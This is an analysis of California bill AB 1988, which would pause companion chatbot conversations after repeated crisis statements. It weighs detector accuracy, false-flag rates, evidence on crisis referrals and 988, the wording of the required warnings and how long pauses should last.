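| Continue with limits | Highest, because it relies on safeguards holding up over a long conversation | Lowest, although scripted replies can still feel like rejection |
| Short pause | Low during the pause, but the same conversation resumes afterward unless something changes | Moderate, and higher if the user cannot tell when it will end |
| Termination | Lowest for that chatbot, provided the user cannot simply open a new chat | Highest, above all for someone who has confided in nobody else |

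Ending the conversation looks like the worst default for people in crisis. It carries the greatest risk of abandoning them, and it loses its main advantage if they can open a new chat or a competitor's app. It makes more sense when a company announces it in advance for a group of users it has decided not to serve, as Character.AI did.

The choice between continuing and pausing is less clear-cut and depends on what the chatbot has been saying. If it is persuading someone to call their sister, stopping it is a mistake. If it has started to agree that they would be better off dead, even a clumsy interruption is safer than another reply. AB 1988 does not make this distinction because its trigger depends only on what the user writes. A drafter could require the monitoring system to check the chatbot's replies too, and to stop the chatbot as soon as they become harmful, without waiting for a second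 crisis expression from the user.

A pause also needs to change something before the chatbot returns, because a chatbot that resumes with the same history may continue as before. The operator could clear that history, or hand the user to a separate model that has only a short summary and strict instructions. In principle, it could do either without a pause, which would address the weakening of safeguards over long chats while letting the user keep talking. But a companion chatbot that suddenly loses its memory might hurt the user as much as one that is gone, as the Replika users' grief suggests.

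Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation and ask what is going on. That would reduce both risks, since the chatbot would stop and the user would not be left alone. But it is by far the most expensive option. Over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT alone, so an operator could offer this help only to those it had good reason to think were in the most danger.

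## Detecting a crisis without flagging too many people

Before an operator can pause a conversation or bring in a human, its software has to identify the few users who need help. The software can miss someone in crisis, or it can flag someone who is fine (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. Adjusting the software to improve one usually worsens the other. Because explicit signs of crisis are rare, even software with excellent specificity can flag more people who are fine than people in crisis.

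### How the software decides

The simplest detector searches each message for words on a list, such as "suicide". It is easy to run and predictable, but it flags a sociology student's essay about suicide and misses "I don't want to be here anymore". AB 1988 would not let an operator rely on keywords alone.

A trained classifier learns from examples people have labeled, then scores each new message. The operator chooses the threshold score at which to act. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* describes a classifier trained on young people's texts to a crisis service, which detected self-reference, negation, low self-worth and absolutist wording. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

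A large language model can instead read the whole conversation and follow written instructions about what counts as a crisis. This comes closest to the "contextual analysis" in AB 1988, and it need not be expensive. One model in a 2026 comparison took about half a second per post and cost roughly a dollar per thousand posts. Operators can also combine methods, as in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, which uses a fast classifier to flag anything suspicious and a slower language model to check the flags.

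Some warning signs appear only over several days. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier worrying messages that ChatGPT can consult in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39%. That figure measures how ChatGPT replied, not how many crises it noticed.

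An operator may not need to keep such notes for long. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* used daily surveys to predict whether young people would wish to be dead the next day, and found that including more than seven days of past surveys helped little. Chats may differ from surveys, but keeping notes for a shorter time would also make it easier to comply with privacy law.

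AB 1988's 72-hour rule uses signals across days crudely, because it only counts flags. If someone's messages grew steadily darker but none crossed the threshold, the count would stay at zero.

### Six statements under the contextual test

The bill's test is whether a statement, read in context, reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others. No court or regulator has applied it, so the answers below are only plausible readings.

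| Statement | Does it meet the test? | Context that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain declaration: "I'm going to kill myself tonight" | Yes | Very little, unless the user is quoting someone |
| Passive ideation: "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up" | Unclear, because a wish to be dead is not quite a desire to harm oneself | A goodbye, or a plan mentioned earlier |
| Novelist's dialogue: "Have Mara tell her brother she wants to die" | No | Details that match the user's own life |
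| Joke: "This spreadsheet makes me want to die lol" | No | Real despair earlier in the chat |
| Report about a friend: "My friend says she's going to kill herself" | No, on the natural reading | Signs that the "friend" is the user |
| Angry threat: "I'm going to kill my brother when he gets home" | Probably, if the anger seems real | An obviously trivial quarrel, or a history of violence |

Passive ideation is the hardest of these for a drafter. Passive wishes would clearly fall outside the bill if it covered only intent, but it also covers "desire", so whether they fall within it is arguable. Users who express passive wishes would get SB 243's crisis referral either way.

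The bill's text, as GovBuddy reprints it, refers to "intent or desire to harm others" without specifying whose intent. Read literally, it covers a user who reports that a friend plans to kill herself, as well as a woman who writes that her husband has threatened to kill her. The Assembly Committee on Health paraphrases the definition as intent to harm "themself or others", which suggests that Pellerin meant only the user's own intent. Pausing a chatbot while someone asks how to get away from a violent partner would be a serious mistake, and adding the words "the user's own" would prevent it.

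### How accurate current systems are

Outsiders know very little about how well the detectors in popular chatbots work. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent". Most published studies use invented messages or social media posts.

The highest scores come from one of the easiest tests. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, it had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages dealt with matters such as appointments and insurance, which are much easier to distinguish from a suicide threat than a song lyric is. On 794 messages from another company's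 dataset, specificity fell to 85.9%, so the filter flagged about one harmless message in seven.

In the same study, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged almost none of the harmless simulated messages, but it caught only 41.9% of the crises. It missed so many partly because the researchers counted problems such as neglect and psychosis as crises, and the tool was never meant to cover those.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with the chatbot Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing which ones a language model had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, but almost half of its flags were wrong. With only six real cases, its true sensitivity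 could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

That judge was a research tool for auditing conversations. The classifier protecting Ash's users in real time did worse. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. A monitoring system separate from the chatbot, which AB 1988's April version allows, can therefore miss crises that the chatbot responds to. An operator would do better to let either the chatbot or the monitoring system flag a crisis.

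Detectors do worst on passive ideation. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit suicide forum into four levels, from no personal risk to an attempt or imminent danger. They compared several AI systems' labels with the psychiatrist's and scored each system from 0 to 1, combining how many posts at a given level it found with how often it was right when it assigned that level. The best score for passive ideation was 0.32. OpenAI's moderation tool put 21 of the 54 passive posts in the most severe category.

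GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were less accurate overall than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labeled the posts and wrote the language models' instructions, which may have favored those models over the moderation tool. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the study can't show how often these systems would flag ordinary users.

Chatbots can also miss a possible crisis. In a pilot study that Hanson describes, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that GPT-4o mini struggled to tell suicidal language from general distress without labeled examples, so the researchers gave it eight examples.

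Crisis detection in a live product can be less reliable for people at higher risk. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. Its crisis banner appeared in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. For one patient, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only his symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal test results, which had no bearing on his risk. More context therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, because a model can give weight to irrelevant details.

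OpenAI may have since fixed this fault. Model updates could also introduce new faults, so a single test before launch would not be enough.

### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI's 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users is still the most useful public estimate of how common crises are (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). OpenAI gave no newer rate in its May 2026 update on detection. The estimate relies on the company's own detection methods, and OpenAI warned that the figure could change significantly as those methods improved.

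Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 show explicit signs of crisis and 998,500 do not. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of the 1,500. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,985 people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are in crisis, is 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. It applies the Verily results to a user's whole week, although the study tested single messages and covered crises other than suicide as well.

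| Detector | Users in crisis it flags | Users in crisis it misses | Other users it flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Verily's filter, as on its own messages | 1,485 | 15 | about 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily's filter, as on outside messages | 1,473 | 27 | about 141,000 | 1% |

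Specificity matters far more here than sensitivity. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes about nine-tenths of the false flags. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would find another 150 people in crisis but would barely change the share of flagged people who are in crisis.

Based on OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. The first detector in the table would wrongly flag around nine million of them each week. AB 1988 would apply only in California, but the proportions would be similar there.

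Flags are more likely to be correct on a service whose users are more often in distress. The judge that Stamatis and colleagues tested had a positive predictive value of 55%, partly because 1% of the conversations they sampled involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At ChatGPT's lower rate, the same accuracy would give about 15%. A rule that works tolerably for a mental health app could therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags on a general assistant.

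Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because a monitoring system normally checks every message. If its specificity is 99.9% per message and a user sends 100 harmless messages in a week, the chance of at least one false flag is almost 10%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they probably aren't, and the system will tend to flag the same people repeatedly, which is better for most users but worse for those few.

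### Why a second flag helps less than it seems

AB 1988's requirement of a second flag within 72 hours would protect well against mistakes if the mistakes were random. Suppose the first detector above catches a second statement in time from 90% of the users it correctly flags, and so pauses 1,215 people in crisis. If each wrongly flagged user had only the usual 1% chance of a second false flag, the detector would pause about 100 other people, and 92% of pauses would be correct.

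But people who trigger a detector once are likely to trigger it again. A novelist working on a suicide scene on Monday will probably still be working on it on Tuesday. The same applies to a bereaved parent, a crisis line volunteer, or someone with a morbid sense of humor. The table shows how quickly these repeat flags reduce the benefit.

| Share of wrongly flagged users flagged again within 72 hours | People paused by mistake | Share of pauses that are correct |
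|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 55% |
| 50% | about 5,000 | 20% |
| 90% | about 9,000 | 12% |

At 90%, requiring a second flag achieves nothing except to delay the pause for people in crisis and miss some of them altogether.

Nobody has published the real figure for a chatbot, but the Ash study suggests that errors repeat. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation and, in the random sample, counted a flag only if at least three runs agreed. In one batch of 10,000 conversations, fewer than 6% received a flag in even one run. If errors had been random from run to run, three runs would very rarely have flagged the same harmless conversation, but this happened 5 times in 600. The judge was rereading the same text, so it might do better on a user's next message, but it clearly misclassified certain conversations consistently.

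An operator could reduce repeat mistakes by giving the monitoring system the moderator's decision. If the moderator found that a user was writing a novel, the system could treat that as context for the next few days. But a novelist can also become suicidal, so the system should still flag a cleared user who plainly states suicidal thoughts of their own. AB 1988 neither requires nor clearly prohibits this feedback.

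### Recognizing a statement and predicting an attempt

All the accuracy figures so far measure whether software interprets a message the same way people do, not whether the user went on to attempt suicide, which is much harder to predict.

Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. They found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. Most of the studies looked at one factor at a time over long periods, so they are little help in predicting what someone will do within hours.

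Statistical models that combine many factors do better, but they have the same base-rate problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models. Most were good at ranking people by risk, but their positive predictive value for suicide deaths was usually 1% or less, meaning that about 99 or more of every 100 people flagged did not die by suicide during the study.

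Software may still be able to detect a crisis expression. Nelson and colleagues mention that clinicians do only slightly better than chance at detecting crises. That may be true of predicting what people will do, but it can't be true of reading messages, because the two clinicians who labeled the study's 1,800 messages agreed on nearly all of them.

For detection, AB 1988 sensibly requires only that operators recognize a crisis. But the law's benefits depend on what would have happened without the pause. Most of the 1,350 users flagged correctly in the worked example would probably not have attempted suicide that week. Some might still have benefited, since distress matters even when nobody dies. Operators should therefore not count each correct flag as a life saved, or assume that users they haven't flagged are safe.

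### What "evidence-based" detection requires

SB 243 already requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and several other states have similar wording. Hanson knows of no accurate, widely validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Connecticut will instead require "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to users, which is not much more precise. Under either standard, operators have to guess what a regulator or court will accept.

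Anthropic's published protocol for its Claude models shows how little information such a duty can produce. It says the company's approach draws on in-house expertise, outside consultation, evidence-based frameworks and industry best practices, but it gives no accuracy figures for the detector. A regulator could not tell from it whether the detector misses one case in ten or nine in ten. In a separate post, Anthropic reports how often its models responded appropriately in tests. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of long-conversation scenarios. But a pause depends on detecting a crisis, which is a different skill from responding well to one.

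Anthropic's detector deliberately covers fiction about suicide and users seeking help for someone else, because it only displays a banner. That is reasonable, since a novelist can ignore a banner. But if an operator used the same detector to trigger pauses, the novelist would lose access to the chatbot until a moderator had reviewed the chat.

AB 1988 makes it harder to avoid flagging too many people because it uses one definition for both the warning and the pause. The Assembly Committee on Health worried that low-risk statements would trigger pauses, though no organization had raised this concern with the committee by its April hearing. In June, the CCIA objected that the definition could cover speech from people who were not in crisis. The CCIA is self-interested, but its objection is well founded given how detectors handle passive ideation.

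A drafter could set a low bar for referral and a higher one for stopping the chatbot. Krishnan and colleagues argue for this kind of graded response because passive distress and active planning call for different care. But in their results, current systems are least reliable at the boundary between the two, where a graded law would need them to be accurate. Clinicians don't define that boundary consistently. In *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, some primary care staff took "active" suicidal ideation to mean having a plan, while others took it to mean recent thoughts or thoughts of killing oneself. A statute that limited pauses to "active ideation" would need to define the term.

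Requiring operators to show how well their detectors perform would be more useful than requiring them to use evidence-based methods. The law could require operators to publish their detectors' sensitivity and specificity on a shared set of long conversations that includes fiction, jokes, slang and passive wishes to die. Operators would also need to report how often moderators overturned flags in real conversations, because no test set will match what users write. Publishing both sets of results would discourage an operator from making its detector so insensitive that it rarely paused anyone.

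### Users who learn what triggers a pause

Users learn from AB 1988's warning that a second crisis statement will stop the chatbot, so those who want to keep talking have a reason not to make one. They could use slang, present their own thoughts as a character's, or change the subject.

People already write about suicide indirectly. Nelson and colleagues included words such as "unalive" in their simulated messages because people use them in real online communities. Operators can add known slang to a detector, but a private code is harder to detect. One Ash user had explained a set of shapes and colors that stood for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A user who wanted to hide their meaning could defeat a message-by-message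 classifier in the same way, though this user wasn't hiding anything from Ash.

If a user stopped being explicit about a crisis, the operator might miss the chance to pause the conversation and also fail to show the crisis referral that SB 243 requires. The chatbot might also respond less carefully. OpenAI's count of explicit statements, or the count in an operator's annual report to the state, could then fall even though users were no better off.

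Krishnan and colleagues warn, from clinical reasoning they did not test, that an excessive response can take away a space where people felt safe to disclose and deter them from seeking help later. No published study appears to have measured whether users become less candid after a chatbot pauses. The effect might be small among people who are too distressed to plan what they say, and larger among those who talk to a chatbot every day and have time to learn its rules. A system that reads conversations across days would also be best placed to notice mood changes in these regular users.

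An operator could reduce users' incentive to hide a crisis by pausing less often and by making the first response useful enough that they don't regret being honest. Keeping the trigger secret would be a poor alternative, because users would work it out after a pause or two and until then wouldn't know why the chatbot had stopped responding.

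## Writing the warning and connecting the user to human help

Being honest with a chatbot helps a person in crisis only if the response leads to help that works. SB 243 and AB 1988 both rely on a referral to connect the user to that help. The referral fails if the user doesn't see it, doesn't act on it or doesn't reach somebody who makes a difference.

### How well chatbots refer users now

Chatbots recognize a crisis more reliably than they respond to one. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Three AI judges scored each final reply against a checklist that a clinician had revised for that conversation. When a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step for connecting the user to help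 in 35.3% of conversations. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

TIME's October article on this research, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), says in its summary that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which is a stronger claim than the results support. A missed step could be as small as leaving out one particular service. The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that the chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. At those rates, a model that had recognized a crisis would offer no route to human help about 2% of the time.

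Two other results matter more for a drafter. In 21% of the incomplete multi-turn cases, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its last reply. Because of its safety filter, one model gave no reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

Most of the longer conversations had only three user messages, so the study can't show what happens after hours of chatting. But it supports keeping the referral visible in a fixed part of the screen, roughly as AB 1988's pause message would, instead of relying on the chatbot to write one each time.

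### The Koko trial

The most relevant test of whether people act on a referral comes from Koko, a platform where users post about stressful situations and help each other see them differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied 39,450 people who joined over six weeks in 2017. Koko randomly assigned each person to a treatment or control group when they joined. Its software later flagged 1,580 of them for posts suggesting a risk of serious, imminent harm. When the software was unsure, three human moderators judged the post, taking 77 seconds on average.

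Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using Koko. The treatment group first had to say how likely they were to use the services. About a fifth chose "very likely" and then carried on too. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not seeking help and could tap one to read a short reply.

Slightly more than half of these reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, and 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police. Some thought their feelings were too intense to share (30.7%), distrusted professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%). The reply about the police stated that fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to emergency visits.

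Koko typically followed up about 11 hours after showing the list. Among the 652 people who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If nobody who ignored the follow-up had used one, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%, which is one extra person using a crisis service for every 23 in the treatment group.

This is a useful gain for a few sentences of text, but the evidence has weaknesses. The outcome was self-reported, 59% of participants never answered, and nobody measured whether those who sought help became safer. Morris also co-founded Koko. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the opening question may have prompted people to seek help, in which case the replies may have done little.

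Both groups could keep using Koko throughout, so the gain did not require a pause. A pause might have increased the gain or driven away the people who just wanted to chat.

### How many users act on what they see

A Dutch trial modeled on Koko's found no such gain. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people whose online self-test indicated severe suicidal thoughts and who had little interest in contacting the helpline. Participants gave their reason for not wanting to make contact. Half then got a reply tailored to that reason, with quotes from counselors and someone who had sought help, and the other half got general advice. Both groups then had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one that led to the helpline. The tailored reply made no clear difference to which button people chose, though it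 slightly raised their stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later.

The two trials are easier to reconcile if much of the effect came from asking the questions. In Koko's trial, only the treatment group had to consider whether it would seek help, whereas in the Dutch trial both groups did. The trials also measured different outcomes, one an immediate click and the other a contact reported hours later.

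Another trial involving Koko had the largest effect. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned people flagged by social media platforms to see either the 988 hotline or a one-minute interactive exercise. The exercise group was less hopeless ten minutes later and about twice as likely to report using the resources it received. The two groups may not have received the same resources, so this doesn't mean twice as many people called 988.

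| What users saw | Share who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Koko's list of crisis services | 39.8% of those who answered, 16.1% of everyone flagged | Own report |
| The same list, with Koko's question and replies | 48.9% of those who answered, 20.5% of everyone flagged | Own report |
| 988 hotline on social media | 38.6% | Own report |
| One-minute exercise on social media | 78.0% | Own report |
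| Ordinary Dutch self-test | Under 10% | Visits to the helpline's contact page |
| Dutch trial, choice of two buttons | 33–36% of those who finished, 22% of everyone assigned | Clicks |

The two Dutch rows are the most interesting for pause screen design. The people in the trial were reluctant to seek help, yet they went on to the helpline far more often than ordinary test-takers. They had volunteered for research, so the comparison is not a fair test. Still, a direct choice between leaving and getting help probably works better than a page the user has to find.

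No operator appears to have published how many chatbot users contact a crisis line after seeing its number.

### What crisis lines achieve

Most people who call a crisis line feel better by the end of the call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould and others, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centers and found that suicidality fell significantly during the calls. The researchers reached 35% of these callers again within three weeks. Among those reached, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not, and 43% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

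In a more recent study, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after their calls. Almost all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. The interviews ended in August 2021, before the Lifeline became 988, and counselors didn't invite callers to take part if they needed emergency services. Without a comparison group, the study also can't rule out that some callers credited the call when their crisis was already passing.

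Results for online chat are weaker. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful and nearly half felt less suicidal afterward. The surveys differed too much to compare directly, but an operator shouldn't assume that a chat link will help as much as a phone call.

Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed 33 studies in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* and judged 80% to be at high risk of bias. Only two were randomized trials, and neither compared calling a crisis line with not calling one. The review also shows that the help callers get depends heavily on who answers. Among 1,431 US calls from 2003 and 2004, helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half, and about one in six fell below minimum standards. In a later trial, callers more often seemed less suicidal by the end of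 the call if their counselor had taken a particular suicide intervention course.

The best evidence on deaths is a study linking 988's launch to 11% fewer suicides among young people than projected. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the reduction was 18.2% in the states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% in states with low uptake. Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. These comparisons make it more likely that 988 saved lives. But the drop in low-uptake states was almost as large as in the whole country, so other causes may explain much of the reduction.

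### Whether 988 could take more people

Demand for 988 is already rising. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that contacts rose 11.5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. In a survey covering 77% of call centers, 71% of respondents reported staffing problems. Pew gives no current answer times, which a drafter would need before sending more people to the line.

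The federal budget request for 2027 anticipates 11 million contacts with 988, or about 210,000 a week. If 16% of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week contacted a crisis line, as in Koko's control group, that would be about 217,000 people. The actual increase would be much smaller, because many of these users live outside the United States and some already call because ChatGPT refers them. It would still be large enough that a state requiring pauses should ask its 988 centers how many more contacts they could handle. If the centers can't keep up, users cut off by a chatbot could be left on hold without support.

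### Borrowing from safety planning

A safety plan is a short list of steps a person will take if suicidal thoughts return, such as contacting particular people. The person usually writes it with a counselor or clinician. In Gould and colleagues' interviews, 73.4% of callers who had made a plan for future crises said the call did "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of callers who had not. But callers with a plan were about as likely as the others to have suicidal thoughts again, and counselors may have found it easier to make plans with people who were already calmer.

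Hoffberg and colleagues suggest that crisis lines adapt a model that combines safety planning with follow-up contact. They note that follow-up requires people to identify themselves, which many callers to anonymous lines don't want to do. A chatbot operator may already have an account and a way to send messages, so it could check on a user the next day more easily than a crisis line could.

Crisis response planning is a similar method that takes a single session. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes strong evidence that it reduces suicidal thoughts and behavior in adults. *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, by Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, tested a version delivered by chat to young people at high risk. A feasibility trial mainly shows whether a method is practical, so this trial is early evidence for teenagers.

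An operator could invite users to write a crisis plan when they are not in crisis, then show it to them during a pause. The plan would give them, in their own words, something to do other than call 988 or wait. A blank form that first appears during a crisis would be much less useful, because nobody would be there to help the user fill it in.

### Links, live transfers and trusted contacts

The direct links to 988 that AB 1988 would require are an easy improvement on a displayed number, and the Dutch results suggest that the links matter. The text option deserves at least as much space as the phone option. In Koko's treatment group, 18.5% of those who answered the follow-up had used a text line, while only 5.2% had used a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and, like chatbot users, were already typing.

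In a live transfer, the operator would connect the user to a counselor and stay with them until someone answered. No trial of this in a chatbot seems to exist, but follow-up studies of crisis calls suggest that a closer connection helps. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, 41.9% of Lifeline callers in one study followed through on a referral to health care. The Veterans Crisis Line can refer callers within the veterans' own health system, and 71% of referred callers who were new to that system attended in person within a week. Veterans have easier access to care than most callers, so the transfer explains only part of the difference. A transfer should also require the user's consent, because most flags on a general chatbot may be false and counselors' time is scarce.

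A trusted contact differs from the other routes because help can arrive even if the user does nothing. AB 1988 would not require operators to let users name one. There is little evidence on how well such features work. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a trial of crisis line programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men who wouldn't seek help themselves. The relatives later reported fewer suicide attempts, but the trial had so many dropouts and reporting errors that its results are weak evidence.

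Notifying someone can also discourage disclosure. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports that young people often avoid mental health services partly because they fear their caregivers will automatically become involved. A gentler option is a button that opens a draft message to a friend, so the user can edit it and decide whether to send it. This might suit people who "just want to chat" better than a hotline.

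### Judging the required sentences

The table lists each statement that AB 1988 would require, as reprinted in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), with an assessment and suggested changes. Nobody has tested these statements on chatbot users, so the suggested changes are informed guesses.

| Required statement | Judgment | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has detected a credible crisis expression (warning) | Sounds clinical, and will often be wrong | Describe the concern and let the user correct it |
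| A second one within 72 hours will stop the chatbot (warning) | Fair notice, but a reason to say less | Put it after the offer of help |
| Acknowledgement of the user's distress (both messages) | Fits what callers valued in counselors, but odd for someone who isn't distressed | Write "if you're going through something painful" |
| Encouragement to seek human support immediately (both) | Sensible but too general to address a particular fear | Add short answers to common fears |
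| Many people feel relief after a short conversation with a counselor (both) | True of callers, but may not persuade anyone to call | Keep it, and explain what happens on a call |
| Reaching out during the pause may help the user feel less alone and more grounded (both) | Suitably cautious | Remove "during the pause" from the warning |
| The pause is meant to interrupt rumination and reduce emotional intensity (pause) | Jargon that makes the user's thinking sound like the problem | Say that the pause is a chance to step away and talk to someone |
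| The pause lasts until a moderator has reviewed the chat and decided what to do (pause) | Necessary, but alarming without details | Say who will read it, how long that usually takes and whom they might contact |
| 988 by call, text and chat (both) | The best-supported part | Make the links large and keep them on screen |

"Detected" does read as a label, because it tells users that a system has reached a conclusion about them. The bill's ban on labeling doesn't cover the warning. At the 12% positive predictive value in the earlier example, the conclusion would be wrong for 88% of the people who saw it. Koko handled this better by asking flagged users what was troubling them and letting them say the flag was a mistake. About a third said they weren't in crisis or had been writing about someone else. But among those who called the flag a mistake and answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they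 had used a crisis service. Operators should therefore let users correct a flag but keep showing them the 988 links.

Announcing a pause probably deters some disclosure, because the two most common barriers on Koko were wanting to chat and fearing the police. A user who reads the warning may expect to lose the chat and, if not told what the moderator can do, may assume the moderator will call the police.

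Reassurance has to be accurate, though. Koko's figure of less than 1% covered crisis line calls in general. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of callers at imminent risk in which counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of cases. Showing the lower figure to users at imminent risk would mislead them. An operator would do better to state plainly when it contacts the police, even if some users then say less.

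A first warning could meet the bill's requirements and still sound humane:

> Our safety system picked up signs that you might be thinking about hurting yourself or someone else. If we've got that wrong, you can tell us. If you're going through something painful, please talk to a person now. You can text, call or chat with 988 using the buttons below. Many people feel relief after a short conversation with a trained counselor. You can keep chatting here. If our system picks up similar signs again in the next 72 hours, the chat will pause until a member of our team has read what you wrote. You won't be in trouble. Reaching out during a pause may help you feel less alone and more grounded.

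This message is well over 100 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis, and it could be as easy to ignore as the dense list that ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg. An operator could put the 988 buttons at the top but couldn't shorten the message much without leaving out something AB 1988 requires.

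## Setting the length of the pause and staffing the human review

The operator promises in the warning that someone on its team will read the chat if it pauses. AB 1988 doesn't require the operator to train that person, or to have anyone on duty when the pause begins. The operator would have to decide how long users may wait, how many reviewers to hire, and what reviewers may do about a chat that worries them.

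### Three ways to end a pause

| | Fixed 20 minutes | Until a moderator has reviewed the chat | Until the user ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, because the screen can show a countdown | Low, unless the operator promises a time and keeps to it | High, because the user decides |
| Cost | Almost nothing per pause | A paid reviewer for every pause, including the mistaken ones | Almost nothing per pause |
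| At 3 a.m. | The chatbot returns at 3:20, and nobody has read the chat | Minutes with a night shift, or until morning without one | The user can return at once |

A fixed timer is cheap and treats everyone alike, but by the earlier estimates, at least three-quarters of users in a severe state would still be in that state when the timer ran out. A user whose timer ended at 3:20 a.m. would get the same chatbot back while most of the people they might call were asleep. If a human review ended the pause instead, its length would depend on the operator's staffing rather than on the user's condition.

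A pause the user can end disrupts people flagged by mistake the least. It would also help someone deeply attached to the chatbot the least, because they would probably end it immediately. It could still work as a referral. In the Dutch helpline trial, which locked no one out of anything, about a third of those who finished chose the helpline over a button marked "exit".

An operator could combine the three by closing the chat for a few minutes, then letting the user return to a more restricted chatbot while a moderator reads the conversation. The user would then lose much less if the review were slow. Nobody has tested this combination, and the April version of AB 1988 would prohibit it.

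### The licensing board's three questions

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill, but its staff asked Pellerin's office whether she would add minimum training for moderators, for example in responding to suicidal crises. They also asked what reasoning or evidence the 72-hour window was based on and whether she would set a time limit for the review.

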